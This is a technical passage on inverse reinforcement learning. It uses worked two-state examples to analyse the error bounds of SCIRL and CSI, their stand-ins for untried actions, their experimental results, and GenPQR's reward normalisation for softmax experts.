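If the penalty on large weights is small, training with Klein and colleagues' large-margin loss would give a weight of $1/0.72$, or about 1.39. SCIRL's bound is scale-invariant, so the calculations below use weights of 1 or −1 for simplicity.

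### One bad estimate

Forgetting to discount the first step raises the estimate for left in A from 7.38 to 8.2. Right scores only 8.1, so the classifier goes left in A. A negative weight would correct this choice but would make the classifier go left in B, where the expert spends nine tenths of its time, so training keeps the weight positive.

The classification error is 0.1, the expert's share of time in A. The error in the score is 0.82 for one action in A and zero elsewhere, so its average spread is $\bar\varepsilon_Q = 0.1 \times 0.82 = 0.082$. SCIRL's theorem then allows a loss of

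$$\frac{8.2}{0.1}\Big(0.082 + 0.1 \times \frac{2 \times 0.9 \times 1}{0.1}\Big) = 82 \times 1.882 \approx 154.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, every value lies between 0 and 10, so no loss can exceed 10. The actual loss is zero, because the learned reward still favours B and the expert is still optimal for it.

Most of the excess comes from two places in the proof. The proof splits the expert's one-step gain, which is zero in both states, into an estimation part and a misclassification part. In A, the best action is worth 0.72 more than the classifier's choice, which contributes 0.072 on average. The classifier's choice is worth 0.72 less than the expert's, which contributes −0.072, so the two parts cancel.

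The proof, however, bounds each part separately, by 0.082 and 1.8. The first bound is close to the true value, but the second is 25 times the true effect because it allows for one action leading to a state worth 10 and the other to a state worth −10. Here the next states are worth 9 and 8.2 on average. The proof then multiplies the total by 82, as if the optimal policy might spend most of its time in A.

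The refinements from the earlier sections remove much of this excess. In the table below, the first column of bounds uses $C_f = 8.2$. The second follows Piot and colleagues in using the coefficient of the policy that is optimal for the learned reward. That policy is the expert's own, so its coefficient is 1.

| Treatment of the misclassification part | Sum of the two errors | Bound with coefficient 8.2 | Bound with coefficient 1 |
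|---|---|---|---|
| Published: twice the largest reward | 1.882 | 154 | 18.8 |
| Range of the reward | 0.982 | 80.5 | 9.8 |
| Gap between the classifier's scores | 0.092 | 7.5 | 0.92 |
| True difference in action values | 0.010 | 0.82 | 0.10 |

The third row gives the sharpened bound. The classifier scores left higher in A by only 0.1, so its mistake has an average loss of 0.01, and the bound falls from 154 to about 7.5. The last row, which a user could not compute, uses the true value of the misclassification part, −0.072.

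The choice of coefficient can matter far more than it does here. *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes* (Scherrer, 2014) compares coefficients for algorithms that search for an optimal policy, and ranks those like $C_f$, which allow any sequence of policies, below those that follow one optimal policy. In some problems only the single-policy coefficient is finite, so a guarantee that uses it can be arbitrarily better.

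To compute Scherrer's best coefficient, we add up the optimal policy's discounted visits to each state and then take the worst ratio, rather than taking the worst state separately at every step. This makes no difference in the two-state problem, because A is the worst state at every step. Scherrer also notes that some choice of training distribution always makes this coefficient finite, but in inverse reinforcement learning the expert's behaviour determines the training distribution.

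None of the bounds in the table is zero, but the theorem's proof also permits using the exact feature expectations. With those, the learned weight chooses correctly in both states, so both errors and the bound are zero. The bad estimate made the classifier's policy worse but did not harm the reward, which is all that SCIRL returns. If the classifier were used as the policy, it would tend to stay in its current state and so spend half its time in A in the long run. Its average value under the true reward, starting from the expert's distribution, is 6.43, which is 2.57 less than the expert's.

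A bound of 154 is therefore not evidence of a bad reward. A somewhat better classifier could not have made the bound useful either. The published theorem improves on its trivial limit only if the classification error is below about 1.4 per cent, and a single mistake in A produces an error of 10 per cent. In this problem, the theorem is informative only for a classifier that makes no mistakes.

### The same error in the other state

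Suppose instead that the estimate for left in A is correct and the one for left in B is too high by the same 0.82, at 9.2 instead of 8.38. With a positive weight, the classifier predicts left in B and disagrees with the expert 90 per cent of the time. With a negative weight, it predicts left in A and right in B, where −9.1 is higher than −9.2. This reduces its error to 10 per cent, so training produces a negative weight. Minimising the large-margin loss also gives a negative weight.

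SCIRL now returns a reward that penalises B. The best policy for this reward goes left everywhere. The expert heads for B at every step, so under this reward it falls short of that policy by 7.2. Under the true reward, the learner falls short of the expert by the same amount, because going left everywhere has an average value of 1.8 and the expert's policy has an average value of 9.

The classification error is 0.1 in both cases, although one reward is right and the other is the reverse of the truth. A user who measured only this error on held-out demonstrations could not tell the two apart. The average spread $\bar\varepsilon_Q$ rises from 0.082 to 0.738 because the faulty estimate is now for the state where the expert spends most of its time. This supports Klein's view that $\bar\varepsilon_Q$ is the term to worry about, but measuring it requires the exact feature expectations. The published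 bound rises only from 154 to 208, and both figures are far above the largest possible loss, so a user can learn almost nothing from the difference.

### CSI with the same mistake

Consider a CSI classifier that gives its chosen action a score of 1 and the other a score of 0. As in the first faulty example, it goes left in A and right in B. Assume that the regression is perfect. The score range is 1 and the classification error 0.1, so CSI's bound is

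$$\frac{0.1 \times 1}{0.1} = 1.$$

The scores are 1 and 0, so the implied reward is 0.1 for the classifier's action and −0.9 for the other. The classifier's policy receives 0.1 at every step, so its value is 1. The expert receives 0.1 in B and −0.9 in A, which averages $0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0$. Its average value is therefore 0, and its loss is exactly 1.

The loss in this example equals the bound, so no one can improve the bound's constants for the classification error without further assumptions. The two are equal because the classifier's one mistake has the largest possible score gap. If the scores in A were 0.55 for left and 0.45 for right, with those in B unchanged, the published bound would still be 1, but the loss would fall to 0.1, which equals the sharpened bound.

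That tenfold improvement would not change the learner's behaviour, because with either set of scores the best policy for the implied reward is the classifier's. That policy goes left in A and loses 2.57 under the true reward.

Comparing the methods by their bounds would therefore mislead a user, because each bound concerns the reward its own method returned. A smaller bound need not mean that the reward is closer to the true one. For the same wrong choice in A, CSI's bound is 1 and SCIRL's is 154, yet SCIRL's reward leads to the expert's behaviour and CSI's does not. CSI builds the classifier's mistake into the reward, so the expert is suboptimal for that reward, and the bound measures by how much. SCIRL can only learn how much to favour B, and the single mistake is not enough to reverse that.

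### A wrong reward for one action

Now suppose CSI's classifier is perfect, with scores of 1 for right and 0 for left in both states. The implied reward is 0.1 for right and −0.9 for left. The regressor reproduces these rewards except for left in A, where it predicts 0.6, which is 1.5 too high. The expert spends a tenth of its time in A, so the regression error is $\varepsilon_R = 0.1 \times 1.5 = 0.15$. If the regressor's test data had states from the expert's distribution and both actions equally often, 19 in 20 predictions would be exact.

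The best policy for the learned reward nevertheless goes left everywhere. In A, this earns 0.6 per step. In B, going left incurs a penalty of 0.9 but returns to A sooner, so it is worth slightly more than going right (3.15 versus 3.07). The policy's value is 4.65 in A and 3.15 in B, which averages to 3.3 over the expert's states. The expert earns 0.1 at every step and has value 1, so its loss under the learned reward is 2.3.

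A policy that always goes left has a concentration coefficient of 8.2, the same as $C_f$, so the theorem allows

$$\frac{0.15 \times (1 + 8.2)}{0.1} = 13.8.$$

The three parts into which Klein splits the expert's loss account for the difference between 13.8 and 2.3:

| Part of the loss | Actual size | Allowance in the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Regression error along the optimal policy's route | 12.3 | 12.3 |
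| Advantage of the optimal policy over the expert under the implied reward | −10 | 0 |
| Regression error along the expert's route | 0 | 1.5 |
| Total | 2.3 | 13.8 |

The large coefficient is fully justified here, because the policy collects the excess of 1.5 on most steps. The slack comes mainly from the second row. Under the implied reward, going left everywhere loses 0.9 per step and is worth 10 less than the expert's policy, but the proof uses only the fact that it cannot be worth more.

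Under the true reward, the learner's average value is 1.8, so it loses 7.2 of the expert's 9. This loss is below 13.8, but the theorem does not guarantee that. If each step in B were truly worth 10 instead of 1, the expert would behave the same way and CSI could return the same reward. The bound would still be 13.8, but the learner would lose 72.

Varying the size of the regressor's mistake shows how suddenly the behaviour changes:

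| Excess reward for left in A | Regression error | Best policy | Bound | Expert's loss under the learned reward | Learner's loss under the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | Right everywhere | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.12 | Left in A, right in B | 5.5 | 0.71 | 2.57 |
| 1.5 | 0.15 | Left everywhere | 13.8 | 2.3 | 7.2 |

The best policy changes when the excess passes 1 and again at about 1.39. The bound grows faster than the regression error because the coefficient also rises, from 1 to 3.57 and then to 8.2. The expert's loss under the learned reward grows smoothly from zero, while the learner's loss jumps. At an excess of 1.01, the expert's loss is only 0.04, but the learner's loss is already 2.57.

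Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, measure how badly a reward fits the demonstrations by the expert's loss under that reward. In their example, an expert chooses a muffin over a cake and a soup. The first candidate reward gives the muffin 0.99, the cake 1 and the soup 0. The second gives the muffin 0, the cake 1 and the soup 0. The expert's choice is not optimal under either reward, but the loss is 0.01 under the first and 1 under the second. Lazzati and colleagues reasonably conclude that the first reward describes the expert's preferences much better, although a learner that maximises either reward would choose the cake.

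## Learning from expert data alone: stand-ins for untried actions, and the test results

A recording of a skilled driver shows what happened after the driver steered left behind the lorry, but not what would have happened if the driver had braked. Both theorems need this information because their error terms depend on the worst action in each state. The driver has five possible actions on the motorway, and the recording shows the result of only one in each recorded state. Longer recordings don't help, because an expert with a fixed policy takes the same action whenever the situation recurs.

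Even so, recordings of the expert are the most natural data to collect, and Klein wanted both methods to work with these recordings alone. Each method therefore uses a stand-in, an invented value for the actions the expert did not take.

### SCIRL's stand-in: a delay of one step

For the action the expert did take, Klein and colleagues add up the features along the rest of the recorded drive. If the drive passes through states $s_1,\dots,s_L$, the estimate is

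$$\hat\mu^E(s_i,a_i)=\sum_{j=i}^{L}\gamma^{\,j-i}\phi(s_j).$$

The sum includes only recorded states, so at $\gamma=0.9$ it covers 88 per cent of the total discounted weight for the first state of a 20-state drive, but only 10 per cent for the last. Klein adds that a single drive is enough when actions have nearly certain outcomes but gives a noisy estimate otherwise.

Every other action gets the same vector, discounted once more:

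$$\hat\mu^E(s_i,a)=\gamma\,\hat\mu^E(s_i,a_i)\quad\text{for } a\ne a_i.$$

To motivate this stand-in, Klein imagines an expert driving a driving-school car with dual controls while a passenger, as a joke, briefly tugs the wheel or touches a pedal. The expert corrects the disturbance at once and so loses only one time step. Klein and colleagues support the stand-in with experiments rather than theory.

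### What the classifier learns from it

Write $\hat\mu_i$ for $\hat\mu^E(s_i,a_i)$. The expert's action then has the score $\theta^\top\hat\mu_i$, which is the expert's estimated value in $s_i$, and every other action has $\gamma$ times that score. The expert's action leads by

$$(1-\gamma)\,\theta^\top\hat\mu_i,$$

so the classifier is right wherever the expert's estimated value is positive. A constant reward of 1 makes it positive everywhere and therefore classifies perfectly, although every policy is optimal for a constant reward. A low classification error therefore no longer rules out uninformative rewards, as it does with true feature expectations.

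SCIRL also makes no use of the expert's recorded actions if the features depend only on the state, as in the 2012 tests. The estimates then depend only on which states the expert visited, so relabeling every "steer left" in the data as "brake" would not change the reward SCIRL returns.

What SCIRL learns therefore depends on the penalty on large weights. The large-margin objective becomes

$$J(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\max\big\{0,\;1-(1-\gamma)\,\theta^\top\hat\mu_i\big\}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2.$$

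As long as the lead is below 1 in every training state, the maximum is always its second term. Setting the derivative to zero then gives

$$\theta=\frac{1-\gamma}{\lambda}\cdot\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\hat\mu_i.$$

The reward weights are proportional to the expert's average discounted feature counts if $\lambda$ is at least $(1-\gamma)^2$ times the largest dot product of the average count vector with any single $\hat\mu_i$. With one feature per motorway situation and $\gamma=0.9$, any $\lambda$ of 1 or more satisfies this, because the entries of each count vector add up to at most 10. With a smaller $\lambda$, states that reach the required lead contribute less or nothing, but the weights are still a sum of the expert's count vectors with nonnegative coefficients. For any $\lambda$, subgradient descent from zero also takes its first step in the direction of the average counts.

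On the motorway, then, SCIRL rewards a situation according to how often the expert visits it in the demonstrations. Later visits count for more because they appear in the sums for all the earlier states of the same drive. At $\gamma=0.9$, the first state of a drive has a weight of 1, the tenth 6.5 and the twentieth 8.8. This weighting suits the published tests, where each drive starts in a random situation that the expert did not choose and would soon leave if it was bad. Situations the expert never visits get a reward of zero.

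Such a reward can work well. An expert who likes speed and avoids collisions spends most of the time in fast, safe situations, and a learner who seeks out the same situations will drive similarly. In the two-state problem, where the expert spends 90 per cent of its time in B, the average counts are 9 for B and 1 for A, so the learned reward favours B, as the true reward does.

The stand-in differs from a true one-step delay because it omits the current state's features, $\phi(s)$. With state features, every action taken in $s$ first collects $\phi(s)$, so a car that lost one step and remained in $s$ would have the feature expectation $\phi(s)+\gamma\mu^E(s,\pi_E(s))$. If we include $\phi(s)$ in the stand-in, the lead of the expert's action becomes $(1-\gamma)V^{\pi_E}_{R_\theta}(s)-R_\theta(s)$. Averaged over $\rho_E$, this is zero for every $\theta$, because the expert's average value is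 its average reward divided by $1-\gamma$. With enough data, training would then return the zero reward. SCIRL can therefore learn from expert data alone only because the stand-in omits $\phi(s)$.

### When the visits mislead

Abbeel and Ng's loop compares the expert with other drivers, but the average counts include no such comparison. A state may be common in the demonstrations only because it is hard to leave.

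Suppose that in the two-state problem going right leads to B with probability 0.3 and going left with probability 0.1. The true reward is still 1 in B, so the expert still goes right, but it now spends 70 per cent of its time in A. The average counts are 7 for A and 3 for B. SCIRL returns a reward that favours A, so the learner goes left everywhere and, under the true reward, loses 1.8 of the expert's average value of 3. Changing $\lambda$ does not prevent this, because A has the larger count whichever state the expert starts from.

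The classification error here is zero. The theorem still holds, but $\bar\varepsilon_Q$ now contains the stand-in's whole error and equals 6.5 if the rewards are 7 and 3. The bound is about 82, although no loss under this reward can exceed 40. More data would not reduce $\bar\varepsilon_Q$, since the error comes from the formula. The bound is useless even under a constant reward of 1. Every action value is then 10, but the stand-in assigns 9 to untried actions, so the bound is at least 10 when the actual loss is zero.

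The stand-in can also mislead the learner when a mistake does far more harm than a one-step delay. In the lorry example, steering left leads to 7.4 steps at top speed and 0.1 collisions, while holding speed leads to 8.0 steps and 1.0 collisions. If this were the only demonstrated state, the learned weights would be proportional to 7.4 for speed and 0.1 for collisions, which is positive because the expert has a few collisions. Under this reward, holding speed is worth 59.3 and steering left 54.8, so the learner would drive into the lorry. The stand-in treats holding speed as a short delay, so it can never give a negative weight to a non-negative feature.

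This is less likely with a separate feature for each situation, because a crash the expert avoids has a weight of zero and the situations on the expert's route have positive weights. But a harmless situation the expert happened never to visit also has a weight of zero, so the weights don't distinguish it from a crash.

Klein warns that the stand-in is probably a poor approximation when the slightest deviation moves the agent into a region it can rarely or never leave. He advises users to watch for such regions when they set up the problem. The lorry example suggests that they should also watch for serious mistakes the expert could recover from, at least when a few broad features describe the task.

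### CSI's stand-in: the lowest reward minus one

CSI's classifier can train on expert data as usual. The gap appears in the regression step, where the recordings give reward samples $\hat r_i$ for the expert's actions only. Klein adds a sample for every untried action in every demonstrated state and gives them all the same reward:

$$\hat r_{\min}=\min_i \hat r_i-1.$$

A regressor that fits these samples well cannot rate an untried action in a demonstrated state above any of the expert's recorded choices. Klein points out that many older algorithms similarly assume that the expert's choice beats the alternatives by some margin.

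The stand-in is exactly right for a classifier that gives the expert's action a score of 1 and every other action 0. At $\gamma=0.9$, the samples for the expert's actions are all 0.1, so the untried actions get −0.9, the same reward that the scores imply. In the two-state problem with the less reliable actions, this version of CSI makes going right optimal, whereas SCIRL's stand-in reverses the preference.

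With other scores, the stand-in can conflict with the expert's behaviour even if the classifier is perfect, the regressor fits every sample and the data cover every state. The expert's value under the learned reward is then the top score $m(s)$. Deviating once lowers the immediate reward by at least 1 and can raise later value by at most $\gamma$ times the difference between the highest and lowest top scores. Copying the expert is therefore guaranteed to be optimal if the top scores vary by no more than $1/\gamma$, or about 1.1 at $\gamma=0.9$. If they vary more, a learner may accept the penalty to reach a state with a high score. The scale of the scores matters because multiplying them all by 100 leaves the classifier's decisions unchanged but makes a penalty of 1 almost irrelevant.

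The stand-in also gives every untried action the same low reward, so overtaking a second later than the expert scores no better than steering into the barrier. As with SCIRL, the resulting discrepancy counts as supervised error in the theorem. Klein and colleagues say that CSI's good results on expert data alone depend on such heuristics.

### The motorway test of 2012

Klein and colleagues first tested SCIRL, with its stand-in, on the motorway simulator. They gave it $n$ drives of $n$ steps each, with $n$ between 3 and 20 (9 to 400 transitions), and repeated each experiment 50 times.

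They compared it with an ordinary classifier trained on the same drives and with a version of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm that was given the exact transition probabilities. For each method they computed the value of the resulting policy under the true reward, averaged equally over all 729 situations. Situations that the expert rarely meets count as much as common ones in this average, so it tests how well a method generalises.

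With about 100 transitions, SCIRL matched Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, and both came close to the expert. The classifier did worse with 400 transitions than SCIRL did with about ten. One run of SCIRL on 400 transitions was roughly 100 times faster than the 70 iterations of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

The classifier was at a disadvantage in this comparison. Its features gave it no way to generalise to new situations, while SCIRL was scored on a policy that was optimal for the reward it found, and finding such a policy requires knowledge of the simulator's dynamics. The test therefore supports the claim that SCIRL can find a useful reward from expert data alone, but it does not show that expert data is enough to learn to drive well.

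### The tests of 2013

Klein's thesis repeats the motorway test with 100 runs and adds a standard problem called the mountain car. A car in a valley is too weak to climb straight to a goal on the right-hand slope, so the driver has to reverse up the left-hand slope first to gain momentum.

The main competing method is relative-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Abdeslam Boularias, Jens Kober and Jan Peters published in 2011. It also avoids solving control problems repeatedly, but it needs transitions from another policy, usually a random one, as well as the expert's. Klein gave it 1,000 random transitions for the motorway task and 5,000 for the mountain car task.

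In the mountain car, the methods received 10, 30, 100 or 300 expert transitions. The two smaller sets usually did not contain a complete trip to the goal. Klein measured the average number of steps to the goal from random starting states, with a limit of 300. With 30 transitions, SCIRL did better than relative-entropy learning or a support vector machine classifier did with any of the four amounts. Once the data included a complete trip, SCIRL was almost as good as the expert.

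In the motorway test, SCIRL again came first in this comparison, but relative-entropy learning was now close behind, and the plain classifier was far below both.

Klein then compared CSI with SCIRL. CSI used a support vector machine and its regression counterpart on the mountain car task, and a large-margin classifier with least-squares regression on the motorway task. The table gives each comparison's p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two methods were equally good on average. Klein treats values below 0.01 as evidence of a difference.

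| Task | Expert transitions | p-value | Better method at the 0.01 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 10 | $1.5\times10^{-12}$ | CSI |
| Mountain car | 30 | 0.38 | Neither |
| Mountain car | 100 | 0.013 | Neither |
| Mountain car | 300 | 0.74 | Neither |
| Motorway | 9 | 0.30 | Neither |
| Motorway | 49 | 0.0089 | CSI |
| Motorway | 100 | 0.0018 | CSI |
| Motorway | 225 | $2.4\times10^{-5}$ | CSI |
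| Motorway | 400 | $2.0\times10^{-50}$ | CSI |

With nine comparisons, a stricter threshold of about 0.001 is safer. At that threshold, CSI's lead remains significant in the mountain car with 10 transitions and on the motorway with 225 and 400. But a small p-value does not mean a large difference. From 49 transitions onward, the motorway results of all three reward-learning methods fall between 6.0 and 7.6, and Klein describes CSI as only slightly better.

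CSI did better on the motorway than the plain classifier, which had performed very badly as a policy, even though CSI's first step was that same classifier. A perfect regression would only have reproduced the classifier's policy, apart from ties. The improvement must therefore come from the stand-in samples and from the regressor's outputs for situations without demonstrations.

One plausible explanation is that the regressor returns roughly zero for situations outside its training data, a small positive reward for the expert's recorded choices and a negative reward for the alternatives. A planner with this reward would move from situations outside the data to ones in it, then copy the expert from there. SCIRL's visit counts have a similar effect, which may be why the two methods perform so similarly.

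### Where the theorems are silent

The mountain-car test is designed to include states that the expert never visits. Each demonstration starts far to the left, with the car at rest or moving left. The car then swings back and climbs to the goal, so it never moves left on the right-hand side of the valley. The learner is also tested from starts in this region, which covers a quarter of the diagram of positions and speeds.

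The expert's share of time in this region is zero, but another policy could enter it easily, for example by reversing halfway up the right-hand slope. SCIRL's concentration coefficient $C_f$ is therefore infinite, and its bound is vacuous. CSI's coefficient can stay finite if the learned policy also keeps out of the region when it starts from the expert's states. But the bound then applies only to those states, so it doesn't cover a car that starts inside the region. The assumption that the expert's driving can lead from every state to every other fails here.

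Both methods nevertheless did well. The theorems cannot explain this, but the design of the test probably can. Klein turned each reward into a policy with least-squares policy iteration, an algorithm that learned from the 5,000 random transitions. The starting points of these transitions covered the whole state space, including the region the expert avoided. The algorithm could therefore learn how to get from that region to states with high reward, while the plain classifier had no data about the region.

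### Which tasks favour a learned reward

Piot and colleagues tested SCIRL on a wider range of tasks in 2013. They generated 100 random decision problems with 50 to 100 states and 5 to 10 actions, and drew 100 sets of demonstrations for each. Each set was a single expert trajectory of 50 to 500 steps. They compared SCIRL and relative-entropy learning with a large-margin classifier, and used the full dynamics to compute the best policy for each learned reward.

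The outcome depended on the true reward. When every state-action pair had its own random reward, the classifier did better than both reward-learning methods as the data increased. When at most one pair in fifty had a reward, or when the reward depended only on the state, the reward-learning methods did better. Piot and colleagues suggest that with rewards everywhere, the best action depends less on the distant future, so ignoring the future does little harm to the classifier's performance, but they acknowledge that they have no proof.

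In a second set of tests, they changed each problem's transition probabilities 50 times after the demonstrations, keeping the same possible next states for each action. For sparse and state-only rewards, SCIRL and relative-entropy learning did better under the new dynamics than the expert's original policy, given enough data. Merely copying the expert, however accurately, could not have achieved this. When every state-action pair had its own reward, the classifier remained the better choice.

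These results are good evidence that rewards learned by SCIRL can carry over to changed dynamics. But the random problems are small, and the planner knew the new transition probabilities exactly.

The inventors of SCIRL and CSI ran all of these tests themselves, on simulated problems. Klein also began work on Atari games and on a robot arm controlled by brain signals, but finished neither. He reports that the difficulty was in optimising the reward, not in finding it. In *Deep Apprenticeship Learning for Playing Video Games*, Bogdanovic, Markovikj and colleagues later trained neural networks to play Atari games from an expert's play, using only the screen's pixels and no information about the game's objectives.

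### Collecting the missing data

The stand-ins are unnecessary if someone can record other actions, for example by driving at random. In Klein's tests, the random sets for relative-entropy learning were often ten to a hundred times larger than the expert sets. Collecting that much random data is easy in a simulator but may be unacceptable on a real road. However, the planner that later optimises the reward usually needs such data too, so a user who has to collect it anyway gains little from a stand-in.

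Klein suggests using the classifier's policy as the initial learner, since it would drive reasonably well from the start. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm could then improve the policy under the learned reward as the policy gradually collects new transitions.

The learner can also choose which demonstrations to ask for. Melo and Lopes, in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the problem as classification, with candidate rewards as hypotheses and actions as labels. The learner starts with a large, finite set of candidate rewards and a prior probability for each. It works out which actions are optimal under each candidate, asks the expert what to do in a state where the answer would be especially informative, and updates the probabilities. The model allows for an expert who sometimes makes mistakes.

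If each answer to a query could rule out half the candidate rewards, ten answers would reduce 1,000 candidates to about one. Melo and Lopes prove that, under suitable conditions, their method converges exponentially fast in the number of queries. The drawback is the computation required, because finding the optimal actions for each candidate means solving a separate control problem.

Queries alone also don't provide what the two theorems require. If the expert says that steering left is the right action behind the lorry, the learner still doesn't know what braking would lead to. Queries are more useful to SCIRL when combined with random driving, because they can supply the expert's next actions, which LSTD-μ needs.

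Some experts don't always choose the same action in the same state. Their recordings therefore contain transitions for several actions from the same state, and the frequency of each choice gives some information about its value. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut, 2025) introduces GenPQR, which is designed for such experts.

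## Experts who vary their choices: from action probabilities to a reward

If a driver behind a slow lorry always steers left, we know only that left is best. If the driver instead brakes one time in ten, we can also estimate how much better steering left is than braking, provided we have a model of why the choices vary. GenPQR and much recent statistical work on inverse reinforcement learning use the softmax expert as this model.

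### The softmax expert

A softmax expert picks each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its action value:

$$\pi_E(a|s) = \frac{\exp\big(\tilde Q(s,a)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\tilde Q(s,a')/\tau\big)}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls the amount of variation. Near zero, the expert almost always takes the best action, and at very high temperatures all actions are about equally likely. The action values satisfy "soft" Bellman equations, in which a smooth function replaces the maximum over actions:

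$$\tilde Q(s,a) = R_E(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,\tilde V(s'), \qquad \tilde V(s) = \tau\log\sum_a \exp\big(\tilde Q(s,a)/\tau\big).$$

In the two-state problem with a reward of 1 for each step in B, going right is still worth 0.72 more than going left. A softmax expert with a temperature of about 0.33 therefore goes right with probability 0.9 in both states. Doubling both the reward and the temperature would leave these probabilities unchanged, so we can infer only the reward divided by the temperature from the expert's choices. Researchers usually set the temperature to 1, as we do in the rest of this section. In these units, the true reward for a step in B is 3.05.

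Economists reached the same formula in dynamic discrete choice, a field that infers preferences from sequences of decisions. In their model, each action's value includes a random shock, drawn anew for each decision. The decision-maker picks the action with the highest total value, but the choices look random to the researcher, who can't see the shocks. John Rust used a model of this kind in 1987 to study when a bus company replaced its engines.

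If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, which has a long tail of high values, the choice probabilities are exactly softmax. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) derives this result and shows that the chosen action's shock exceeds the distribution's mean by $-\log\pi_E(a|s)$ on average. In the two-state problem, this difference is 2.30 for going left and 0.11 for going right. The expert rarely goes left because doing so requires a large shock.

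Machine-learning researchers usually assume instead that the expert earns a bonus for acting unpredictably, equal to the temperature times the entropy of the action probabilities, $-\sum_a\pi_E(a|s)\log\pi_E(a|s)$. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this bonus equals the average shock of the chosen action, so both models give the same values and probabilities. But they find it unclear why people would care about the entropy of their own behaviour. In the shock model, a driver who brakes one time in ten has a good reason on that occasion, perhaps a car in the mirror, whereas in the entropy model the driver brakes for variety.

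### The logarithm of the probabilities is already a reward

Taking logarithms of the softmax formula gives $\log\pi_E(a|s) = \tilde Q(s,a) - \tilde V(s)$. Replacing $\tilde Q$ with the right-hand side of its Bellman equation and rearranging gives

$$R_E(s,a) = \log\pi_E(a|s) + \tilde V(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,\tilde V(s').$$

The last two terms are a shaping term with potential $-\tilde V$, so the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities equals the true reward up to shaping and explains the expert's behaviour equally well.

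We can also check this directly. If the reward is $\log\pi_E$ and we assume the soft value is zero in every state, the action values are $\log\pi_E(a|s)$. Their exponentials are the action probabilities, which sum to 1. The soft value is the logarithm of this sum, so it is zero, as assumed.

Any other bounded function of the state can replace $\tilde V$ in the formula. Belomestny and colleagues show that this function becomes the soft value under the resulting reward and that the action probabilities stay the same. The formula covers every reward that produces the expert's action probabilities.

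Rawat and Rust call this reward, the logarithm of the action probabilities, the "trivial estimator". Its soft value is zero for any transition probabilities, so the old action probabilities remain optimal however the dynamics change, as they do with the CSI classifier whose scores are all 1 or 0.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a common form of inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the reward under which the expert falls least short of the best soft value. They show that if the candidate rewards are the logarithms of a set of policies, this search is equivalent to behaviour cloning by maximum likelihood over the same policies, on any dataset. Learning a reward can therefore improve on behaviour cloning only if the user restricts the reward in some other way. Coherent soft imitation learning, which the next section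 discusses, also starts from the logarithm of a policy.

### GenPQR: choosing one reward

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, which its authors revised in November 2026, restricts the reward through a normalisation. The user names a reference policy $\nu$ and, for each state, the average reward $k(s)$ that it earns there:

$$\sum_a \nu(a|s)\,R(s,a) = k(s).$$

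In the simplest case, the reference policy always takes one action whose reward is known to be zero, such as doing nothing. Another option is to make the rewards in each state add up to zero.

Averaging the formula for $R_E$ over the reference policy turns the normalisation into an equation for the soft value:

$$\tilde V(s) = k(s) - \sum_a\nu(a|s)\log\pi_E(a|s) + \gamma\sum_a\nu(a|s)\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,\tilde V(s').$$

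This is the ordinary Bellman equation for the value of following $\nu$ when the reward is $k - \log\pi_E$. It contains no maximum and has exactly one bounded solution, so exactly one reward satisfies the normalisation and explains the expert. This is the paper's Theorem 1, which requires every action to have a positive probability.

GenPQR estimates this reward in four steps:

1. Train a classifier that outputs probabilities on the expert's states and actions, and take logarithms to get $\hat u(s,a) = \log\hat\pi(a|s)$.
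2. Choose the normalisation, $\nu$ and $k$.
3. Estimate the action value $Q^\nu$ of the reference policy under the reward $\hat u - k$, which solves $Q^\nu(s,a) = \hat u(s,a) - k(s) + \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\sum_{a'}\nu(a'|s')Q^\nu(s',a')$.
4. Return $\hat R(s,a) = Q^\nu(s,a) - \sum_{a'}\nu(a'|s)Q^\nu(s,a') + k(s)$.

The regressions come in the third step. Start with an estimate of zero everywhere. For each recorded transition $(s_i,a_i,s_i')$, compute the target

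$$y_i = \hat u(s_i,a_i) - k(s_i) + \gamma\sum_{a'}\nu(a'|s_i')\,\hat Q(s_i',a'),$$

fit a regressor that predicts $y_i$ from $(s_i,a_i)$, and use its output as the next $\hat Q$. Each round shrinks the error of the starting estimate by a factor of $\gamma$. The recorded next states take the place of the transition probabilities, as in CSI, and the user never has to look for an optimal policy. Like SCIRL, GenPQR evaluates one fixed policy, but here the user chooses which.

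### The two-state problem again

The expert goes right with probability 0.9, so the log-probabilities are −0.105 for right and −2.303 for left. Left is the reference action, with a reward of zero. Going left forever adds −2.303 at every step and has the value −23.03. Going right once and then left forever has the value $-0.105 + 0.9\times(-23.03) = -20.83$. The difference, 2.20, is the reward for right in both states. It equals ln 9, the logarithm of the odds of going right.

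Suppose the classifier estimates the probability of going right as 0.95. The reward of right over left becomes ln 19, or 2.94, which is 34 per cent too high. Such an error is common in small samples. If the estimate for a state is the share of 20 recorded visits on which the expert went right, it equals 0.95 more than a quarter of the time. The error would not affect a method that used only the top-scoring action, because the classifier still ranks right first.

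Errors also spread from one state to another. If the estimate is 0.95 in A but correct in B, the learned reward for going right is 3.44 in A and 2.70 in B. Because the reward for going left is fixed at zero, a lower estimated probability of going left makes A seem more valuable. Going right tends to lead away from A, so the immediate reward for going right in B has to rise to explain the same choices there.

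### Which normalisation?

Even with perfect probabilities, the reward of 2.20 for going right differs from the true reward, which is 3.05 for each step in B whatever the action. The normalisation set the reward for going left in B to zero, but that action does earn a reward. The two rewards differ only by shaping, so the mistake could not have been detected from any amount of data about the expert.

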